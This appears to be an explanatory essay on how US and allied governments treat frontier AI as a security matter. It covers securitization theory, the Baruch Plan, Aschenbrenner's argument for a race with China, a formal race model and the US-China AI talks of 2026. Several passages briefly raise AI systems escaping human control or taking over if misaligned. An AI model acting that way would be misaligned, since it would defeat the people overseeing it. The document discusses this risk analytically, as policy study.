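# The securitization of frontier AI by militaries and national security agencies

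## What it means to treat a technology as a security threat

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept that an issue threatens the survival of something they value, and therefore accept measures that ordinary politics would rule out. European scholars of international relations coined the word near the end of the Cold War, and others have since used it to study migration, epidemics, climate change and cyberattacks. It also describes much of what the United States government has done about artificial intelligence since 2024. Officials speak of a race with China, and the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) buys models from leading AI companies. Testing of new models has moved from a civilian institute to the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's signals intelligence and code-security agency. Britain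 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers fear that such abilities bring catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm. This could happen through misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen, or through loss of human control, such as a system pursuing aims its developers never intended and cannot stop it from pursuing. In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from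 AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*).

Safety advocates outside the military and intelligence agencies had been warning about this risk for years before Washington began treating AI as a security matter. A security framing may displace their concern, but it may also bring that concern to agencies with far more money and legal power than any research institute.

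### Who makes the claim and who must accept it

The standard account of securitization comes from the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. As Baele and Thomson explain in *Securitization Theory*, a securitizing actor, such as a political leader, bureaucracy, lobby or pressure group, declares that a referent object, the thing in need of protection, faces a threat to its existence. The declaration alone is only a "securitizing move", and many such moves fail. A move succeeds when an audience accepts both the description of the threat and the emergency measures the actor wants, which depends partly on the speaker's standing and the setting.

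Suppose a defense secretary tells a congressional committee that a rival state is about to steal a model able to shut down the power grid, and asks for authority to seize the developer's servers. The secretary is the actor, the nation is the referent object, the committee is the audience, and the seizure is the exceptional measure. If the committee tells the secretary to come back with an ordinary bill, the secretary has made a securitizing move but has not securitized the issue. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the 1998 book's description of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". In practice, that tends to mean secrecy, compulsion, or money and authority that bypass the usual procedure.

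Wæver had taken the idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied sentences that perform an action rather than describe something, such as "I do" at a wedding. On this view, an official who calls something a security matter is claiming a special right to deal with it. The claim does not show whether the danger is real. A pathogen designed with AI would kill people regardless of what officials had called it, and saying that a government has securitized AI does not accuse it of bad faith. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the same point, using "securitization" to mean that the portrayal of a threat has persuaded people.

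Later scholars found this account too dependent on speeches. Baele and Thomson describe research on practices, such as building border walls, linking databases and creating specialist institutions, that can turn an issue into a security issue without any dramatic declaration. This matters for AI because transferring duties from one agency to another, or allowing only people with a security clearance to read a test result, can make it a security issue in the same way.

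### Why Wæver wanted less security

In the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver disputed the common view that more security is simply good. He argued that because the state and its elites ultimately decide what counts as a security problem, those in power can always try to use the label to gain control of an issue. This lets them change the rules while others are pressing them for changes they don't want.

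Wæver's main evidence came from communist Eastern Europe, where regimes tied public order to their own survival and could therefore treat contact with the West as a mortal danger. During détente, West German governments tried to remove the threats that these regimes used as excuses. Wæver thought this policy had softened the regimes, though he did not credit it with bringing them down in 1989. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" The theory's term for this is desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary bargaining.

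He then asked whether environmental activists should present pollution as a security threat, and answered no. Security, as states have practiced it, concerns a contest of wills in which one side tries to force another to submit, while environmental damage is mostly unintended. Calling it a security matter also gives the state the leading role in dealing with it, which Wæver described as "not always an improvement". AI risks can be deliberate or unintended. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has hostile intent, but a lab that loses control of a system through haste or error is more like a polluter, at least until the system acts on aims of its own. A security agency trained to look for enemies may be slow to notice that kind of failure.

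Wæver quotes a serious argument for securitization from Buzan, who says that invoking national security has enormous power to mobilize a society and that a large enough threat may require urgent and unprecedented responses. Ordinary lawmaking takes years, while AI capabilities change within months. Security agencies hold classified knowledge of weapons and foreign programs, without which nobody can properly judge whether a model's answer would help build a bomb. They also know how to guard secrets against other states, and the government can compel companies to act in an emergency, which an adviser cannot do. Wæver's worry about elites also rested in large part on the example of one-party states. The danger is smaller where courts and a legislature can still overrule an exceptional measure, but how much smaller depends on whether they know what the agencies are doing.

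### Humanity as the thing to protect

The 1998 theory dealt mostly with nations, but catastrophic risks from AI and nuclear war cross borders. For such cases, Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, added the idea of macrosecuritization, which is securitization on a scale larger than one nation, here with humanity as the referent object. They argued that it is rare because states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, whereas someone speaking for the whole species has trouble finding an audience.

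In his dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears draws on history to explain why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. According to the abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can speak for humanity and enforce its decisions. The powers can see the danger as a threat to humanity that requires joint restraint, or as a threat from a rival that requires the nation to get ahead, which Sears calls national securitization. When the second view prevails, Sears argues, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger and the joint effort fails. Which view prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what leaders believe about threats.

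Attempts to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War are one of his three main case studies. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson. Its board of consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) set out the board's proposals, which went beyond inspection and would have had an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. This was a highly exceptional measure because it asked every government, including the only one with the bomb, to give up national control over the most powerful weapon in existence.

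Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He explicitly spoke for humanity, telling the delegates, "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). But he also wanted penalties that no great power could veto, and he proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. To Soviet diplomats, this meant opening their country to inspectors while the Americans kept the bomb. They proposed banning the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards.

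Neither side changed its position much. The sociologist Edward Shils recorded in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union twice refused the majority's reports, in December 1946 and September 1947, and that the majority found the Soviet proposals of June 1947 an inadequate basis for control. The commission gave up after nearly two years. Meanwhile, Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information with other countries even as American diplomats offered to internationalize the field. An arms race followed, and according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*, the national security state of the early Cold War pushed aside the assessments and activism of the scientists who had campaigned for international control.

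All of Sears's conditions were against the plan. One country had the bomb and everybody expected others to get it, the American lawmakers who mattered wanted secrecy, and leaders on each side thought the other was the more likely source of ruin. Still, the idea was not a fringe one, since the American government had sponsored the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the same negotiations for lessons about newer technologies, and its summary includes the finding that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

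### What the history can and cannot bear

The atomic case is imperfect evidence that the choice of narrative decides the outcome, because Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. A state whose main rival has a monopoly on a decisive weapon has strong reason to want its own, whichever narrative its diplomats hear. Sears can answer that he never called narrative the only cause, since he also lists the distribution of power as a condition. But giving more weight to that condition leaves less for the narrative to explain.

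In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute that also disputes some of Sears's views, Belfield (2023) notes that Sears counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union went on to cheat and ran the largest biological weapons program in history. By contrast, Belfield considers the limits on missile defense an excellent example of great powers agreeing on restraint. The two superpowers accepted those limits in 1972 as rivals, each concerned with its own survival, which suggests that national security reasoning can lead to restraint as well as to a race.

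Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells go further and argue that national securitization may be a step towards protecting humanity, provided that officials see the danger in the technology. States dismantled their biological weapons programs on national security grounds and only later negotiated the convention. A government that fears AI-assisted bioterrorism on its own soil may force developers to limit what their models reveal about biology, which makes every other country a little safer. A government that makes its labs lock up their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to keep them from China also keeps them from terrorists. It is also easier to get one state to act than to convene all of them. If officials see the danger in a rival, the two researchers expect militarization, less caution, and in the extreme case a preemptive strike on another country's data centers. This seems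 the most useful amendment to Sears, because it shifts attention from the referent object to what officials think the threat is and what they do about it.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a different objection: they doubt that success would be so welcome. In a world of unequal states, a powerful government or what they call "a global security elite" would likely decide what "humanity" needs. Habits of secrecy and surveillance developed for national security would then spread to the whole planet. They cite a well-known paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on civilization-ending inventions as a sign that such thinking can lead to pervasive global surveillance. Whether the referent object is humanity or the nation therefore does not by itself determine whether the measures will be good.

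### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, published in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, is also one of the few attempts to measure how Americans talk about AI as a security matter. They coded twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press, using thirty codes such as "militarization", "regulation" and "adversary". They sort the results by whose survival is at stake and by the kind of reasoning used. Most of the government texts concern the nation's survival, while most of the statements from scientists who speak of existential risk concern humanity's. Speakers who reason from threat name an enemy and an imminent harm and ask for exceptional measures, while those who reason from risk describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, people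 trade one good against another and nobody's survival is at stake.

The researchers classify claims about AI by whether they concern humanity or a nation, and by whether they reason from threat or from risk. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as a claim about a threat to humanity, because it refers to extinction and places AI alongside nuclear war. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as claims about a risk to humanity, because the scientists ask for research and an international regime rather than emergency powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay falls under national threat, with China as the enemy.

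Government documents also differ sharply. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounts for 20.3% of the codings and "militarization" for 1.6%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, the figures are 3.3% and 10.7%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. This is partly because Congress had asked the commission to write about national security. But across the whole set of texts, the code "catastrophic" appeared together with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". The people who wrote about catastrophe and those who wrote about military power seem not to have been discussing each other's concerns. The 25 texts, none later than 2024, cannot show what agencies did next, but they do show how little common language there was as the treatment of AI as a security issue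 accelerated.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage AI as a risk and eventually return it to ordinary politics. They work at an organization devoted to global catastrophic risks and are not arguing for less concern about AI. They argue that treating AI as a security threat lets governments bypass normal decision-making, diverts money from other needs, sustains a sense of permanent crisis, and makes agreement with rivals harder. Risk management suits long-term planning and international cooperation better because it doesn't require an enemy. They acknowledge that it also has drawbacks, mainly a diffuse insecurity that people come to accept as normal.

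Ordinary regulation could deliver much of what safety advocates want. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, which the researchers compare with what regulators already require of drug makers and airlines. But they concede that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. Their preference for ordinary politics comes from the theory and from experience in other fields, not from the coded texts, and it assumes a government willing to regulate. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Advocates who cannot get a safety rule through ordinary politics may well prefer a security agency's involvement to having no part of government take an interest.

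### Displacement and absorption

When a government starts to treat AI as a security matter, the result for catastrophic risk can be displacement or absorption. Displacement means that the security framing pushes catastrophic risk off the agenda. Absorption means that security bodies take up catastrophic risk themselves, often after redefining or narrowing it. Official speeches are poor evidence of either outcome, since a minister can praise safety while closing the office that works on it. Funding, legal duties and staffing are better evidence because they are harder to fake.

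| Sign | Displacement | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Funds for work on catastrophic risk shrink or go to military uses of AI | Security bodies pay for such work themselves |
| Mandates | The duty to deal with the risk lapses | A security agency acquires the duty, perhaps only for cyberattacks or weapons |
| What evaluators test | Tests for catastrophic harm stop | Tests continue, with a choice of dangers that suits the agency |
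| What they publish | Reports end because the work has ended | Reports end or thin out because the results are classified |
| Who is in the room | Safety advocates leave and nobody with their expertise replaces them | Cleared officials and contractors take over the subject |

The main difficulty, as the publication row shows, is that an agency that has stopped testing for loss of control looks the same from outside as one that tests for it in secret. Researchers then have to rely on budgets, statutes and the testimony of former staff, which sometimes will not be enough to tell the two apart. Both outcomes can also occur at once, for instance if an agency takes over the study of AI-designed pathogens and nobody takes over the study of systems that escape human control. A program may also close for reasons unrelated to security. An administration that dislikes regulation could cut safety work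 without mentioning China, and that would not be displacement in the sense used here.

The first questions to ask about any episode are who made the security claim, what they said was in danger, and from whom or what. A claim that China endangers the United States and a claim that an AI system endangers everyone may both be about security, yet lead to opposite policies. The next questions are what measure followed, and whether it went beyond ordinary politics or was a routine purchase described in dramatic language. Then comes the question of what happened to catastrophic risk, judged by the five signs. The final question is who gained or lost access to the decisions and the test results.

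## The argument that the United States must beat China to advanced AI

Much American policy on frontier AI since 2024 rests on the claim that China may build the most powerful systems first, and that a country that comes second may never catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument at length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, would arrive around 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow soon after. In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI.

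The referent object in this claim is an alliance of democracies, and the threat is a rival state. But Aschenbrenner also worried about loss of control and new weapons of mass destruction, and he presented an American lead as the best protection against both, so his essay is partly an argument about catastrophic risk. His case for an American lead has three premises: that the leader in superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, that China can compete for the lead, and that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful.

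### Decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner argued that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night, compressing a century of military invention into less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of missile interceptors.

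One weakness of the analogy is that by 1991 the coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and trained its crews, whereas a lead in research still has to become something an army can use. The Cipher Brief article *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months militarily meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Anthropic disagrees in *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China, writing that within weeks a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting or in finding software flaws. The delay probably depends on the type of weapon. A cyber unit can start using a better model the day it gets one, but building and crewing a drone fleet takes longer.

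Aschenbrenner would reply that the lead would not stay small. The think tank IAPS explains the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Once one group automates AI research, its systems help build better systems, which can turn a short head start into a very long one. IAPS also warns that a superintelligence might take over if its makers fail to align or control it. Automating AI research, which would make a lead decisive, is therefore also the process most likely to end in disaster for the leader.

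People also disagree about how soon this could happen. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare two months after the essay came out, objected that its case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), whose author largely delegated the work to Anthropic's model Claude, checked the predictions as of March 2026 and found that revenue was the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and the best figure at the time of the check was $60 billion. His forecast was off by less than a factor of two, which does little to refute him.

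### Chinese competition and the value of a lead

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete in advanced AI, though many people in the industry thought American export controls on chips had made that impossible. Chinese factories could already make chips of the generation used in Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electric power to be the scarcest input for the largest training clusters, and in a decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs were ahead in algorithms, but their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or the weights of a finished model.

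Aschenbrenner wrote that Beijing would make an all-out attempt "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI." He did not claim that the attempt had already begun, but he urged Americans to plan on the assumption that it would.

His case for caution starts from the same rivalry. He wrote that controlling systems smarter than people may require a pause at a critical moment, such as a six-month delay, or diverting a large share of computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. A country with a two-year lead can do this without losing its lead, but a country with a two-month lead cannot, and will probably push ahead whatever its engineers advise.

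He dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash program would bring an enormous advantage, and no agreement could hold. He thought a deal would become possible only once the United States was clearly going to win. It could then offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

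The argument's premises conflict, because the more decisive a lead is, the harder it is to give up any of it for safety. If a lead of a few months could disarm a nuclear power, any general would consider it reckless to give up six of those months for safety, and few presidents would overrule the general while the other side's progress was uncertain. A government that expects its nuclear forces to become useless also has a reason to attack before that happens. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this second problem, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least at the beginning, but he thought a large American lead was still probably the safest course. He gave no mechanism that would make the leader use its lead for safety.

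### How lab leaders and officials used the argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in the Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that the choice was between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one, with no third option. His proposals still addressed safety, through international norms and perhaps a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By May 2025 he was also using the race to argue against regulation. He told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership, although in 2023 he had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models.

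Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use powerful AI to gain "robust military superiority". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares this with Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage and with Nick Bostrom's older term "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Amodei's version is milder because the coalition would also share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support.

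Anthropic developed the argument in its 2026 paper, which describes two possible worlds in 2028. In the better one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The company says such a close contest would push labs on both sides to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go best if the United States is in a position of strength. It also doubts that "race" is the right word, because there may be no point at which one side has won for good.

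The paper then recommends three kinds of policy: tighter controls on chips, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model), and support for American AI exports. All three would lengthen the American lead without requiring American labs to use the extra time for safety. They would also help Anthropic commercially, since it competes with the Chinese companies affected. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

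Vice President JD Vance went much further at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned other governments against building their AI on technology from authoritarian states. He said he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he told his audience to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, since the rules might protect those companies from competitors. Aschenbrenner had wanted an American lead partly as a means to safety, while Vance presented concern about safety mainly as something that might make America lose its lead.

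The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, is harder to classify. It describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and begins with deregulation. But it also calls for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods of controlling AI systems, partly on the grounds that commanders cannot rely on systems whose behavior they cannot predict. It directs CAISI, the civilian testing center, to evaluate frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan thus adopted some of the safety advocates' agenda, but it reduced catastrophic risk to dangers that a defense official would recognize and included nothing like Aschenbrenner's pause.

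### A model of the race

About a decade before the essay, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described such a race in a short mathematical model. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

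A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives the rival's AI a probability of success below *s* − Δ. If the rival holds back, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival does at least as well by holding back if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the rival to overtake, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if that ratio is above 1.

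With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Rival's expected value if it holds back | Upper limit of its value if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of a larger lead and advocates of better relations can both draw on this model, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Keeping the lead at 0.2 and cutting enmity to 0.25 would have the same effect. A policy that doubles both the lead and enmity leaves safety unchanged. Chip controls may well increase both, and whether they make the world safer then depends on which increases by the larger proportion.

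Both teams have the same enmity in the model, but the derivation shows that only the follower's matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. If the United States leads, American safety depends on how much China fears an American victory. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference and shared benefits is a sensible way to reduce that fear, but he would make it only once victory was assured, whereas in the model it helps while the rival can still catch up. Announcing that the winner will be able to disarm everyone else would tend to increase the fear.

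Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. In their model, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, and about a 67% chance if both know both teams' capabilities. With five teams and full knowledge, the chance rises to about 83%. Accurate spying on a rival's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, although the researchers note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

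The model has no theft, sabotage or war, and no prize for coming second. The paper also acknowledges that real teams, unlike those in the model, would be unsure of one another's capability and of how safe their own systems are, would feel different degrees of enmity, and would adjust over time. In the model, precautions always slow a team down. But commenters on the paper, in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, suggest that some kinds of safety make a system work better, which would give even a hostile team a reason to invest in them. They also propose adding a government regulator to the model.

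The most important fact that the argument about China omits is probably that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing one another as well as Chinese companies. A national lead of a year does little to make a lab more cautious when its nearest competitor is a few weeks behind and based in the same city. To use the national lead for caution, the government would have to slow all the American labs at once, or the labs would have to agree among themselves to slow down.

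### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics who use Sears's work on threats to all humanity say that *Situational Awareness* helps bring about what it predicts. Aschenbrenner presented the contest as close to inevitable and named China as the enemy. Once officials believe that national survival depends on supremacy, they will race even if the other side is not really competing, and their preparations will give the other side a reason to start. The critics add that he barely considered treating superintelligence itself as the common threat. They also doubt his plan to slow down later, because governments that have mobilized against a rival seldom relax when they pull ahead. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany's defeat.

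The reply is that the United States and China are rivals regardless of what Americans write. China announced in 2017 that it meant to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022, well before the essay. Anthropic points out that Beijing's large programs to build its own chip industry also began years before those controls, so Washington did not provoke them. On this view, a government that relied on Chinese restraint and was wrong might have no chance to correct the mistake.

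Both sides are partly right, since a race can exist and still get worse. There is better evidence that American actions affect Chinese ones than that the essay had any effect. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) agreed that more American curbs would only drive Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. By November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reporting few Chinese orders for the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, as China tried to build its own. An essay can make some measures easier to sell in Washington, but the controls came before this one, and nobody has shown that Beijing changed course because of it.

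### What China is pursuing, and how far behind it is

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China pursuing superintelligence as a decisive weapon, or at least being likely to. China's published plans emphasize adoption instead. The government's AI+ program, launched in August 2025, aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Anthropic, a critical observer of China, also describes the program as a way to spread AI through the economy and the state, especially in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A country could do all this with models somewhat behind the best. But the heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have named AGI as their goal.

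The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use AI for warfare. Its strategists hope that "intelligentization" will help it catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. Anthropic reports that the PLA is buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks. The program is serious and gives Americans good reason for concern. It is also much like the Pentagon's, and it doesn't require anyone to reach superintelligence first.

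A state project to reach advanced AI first would probably also concentrate computing power in a few hands, put researchers under tight security, and end the release of model weights. Chinese labs have published the weights of many of their best models, which seems inconsistent with treating AI as a weapon that will decide the balance of power. Anthropic says these labs have begun to keep their strongest models to themselves. The motive could be commercial, but the change is worth watching. The evidence so far suggests that China is competing hard for economic and military advantage from AI, but there is much weaker evidence that its leadership shares Aschenbrenner's goal. He would answer that the leadership may adopt it quickly.

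The Cipher Brief reported in mid-2026 that the best open Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by three to six months. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of that size when it released its V4 model, and the research group Epoch AI put it closer to seven months. In May, Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead. Such figures compare public models, so they leave out models that labs have built but not released. In April, for example, Anthropic had given a powerful model, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners.

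China is much further behind in computing power. An analysis that Anthropic cites expected Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting data centers abroad and distilling American models, and that the gap would widen if Washington stopped these practices. That is plausible, but the labs also have excellent researchers, as Anthropic says, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor contributes.

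These numbers are hard to reconcile with the belief that the current race improves safety. Two years after the essay, with export controls in force throughout, the American lead was closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. A six-month pause would have used up most or all of it. One could conclude that Washington should enforce the controls far better, and also that a safety plan should not depend on a lead the United States has struggled to keep.

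### The talks of 2026

Despite their rivalry, the two governments have begun to talk about AI. They had a precedent from November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay was published, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

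According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) welcomed this as a more pragmatic approach, while the specialists DigiChina's *Forum* consulted thought the new channels were promising but uncertain. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi came to Washington. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators took American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing.

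The Washington summit in September produced written commitments. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese State Council said in November. The texts differ on what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also calls it AI throughout.

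Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would lead either side to use it, or what that side would have to tell the other. A stolen model, an AI system that escapes its developer's control and a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese model could all count as incidents, and each government would have reasons to keep quiet about some of them. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

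Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in two different ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that nobody would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version would allow many autonomous strikes, and under either version it is unclear whether a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

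The agreement is only verbal. Voice of America reported in November that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. She reported that China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is a general principle and not a rule for armed forces. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

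Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne reported that he saw no conflict between competing for supremacy and requiring a human to take part in a major attack. Aschenbrenner had thought rivals could not reach a safety agreement limiting the race while it was still close. The talks do not disprove this, because nothing said or written in 2026 restrains either country's development of AI.

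*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Yet his administration agreed to the channel. An official who cares only about American lives has good reason to want a warning if a Chinese system runs out of control, and a Chinese official has the same reason to want a warning about an American one. Fear of each other may have moved the two governments where years of appeals on behalf of humanity had not, but the channel also requires very little of them. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have required states to give up national control over their most dangerous technology.

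But other causes could explain the result just as well. Prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules in the weeks before the September announcement, so public concern about the danger to everyone may have helped put AI on the agenda. The channel was also part of a package that included lower tariffs, coal purchases and two pandas for an American zoo, and the two leaders may have chosen AI incidents because they wanted a successful summit and the subject was easy to agree on. If fear of accidents was the main cause, we should see the two governments define what counts as an incident and report incidents to each other, even when relations sour. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

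## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

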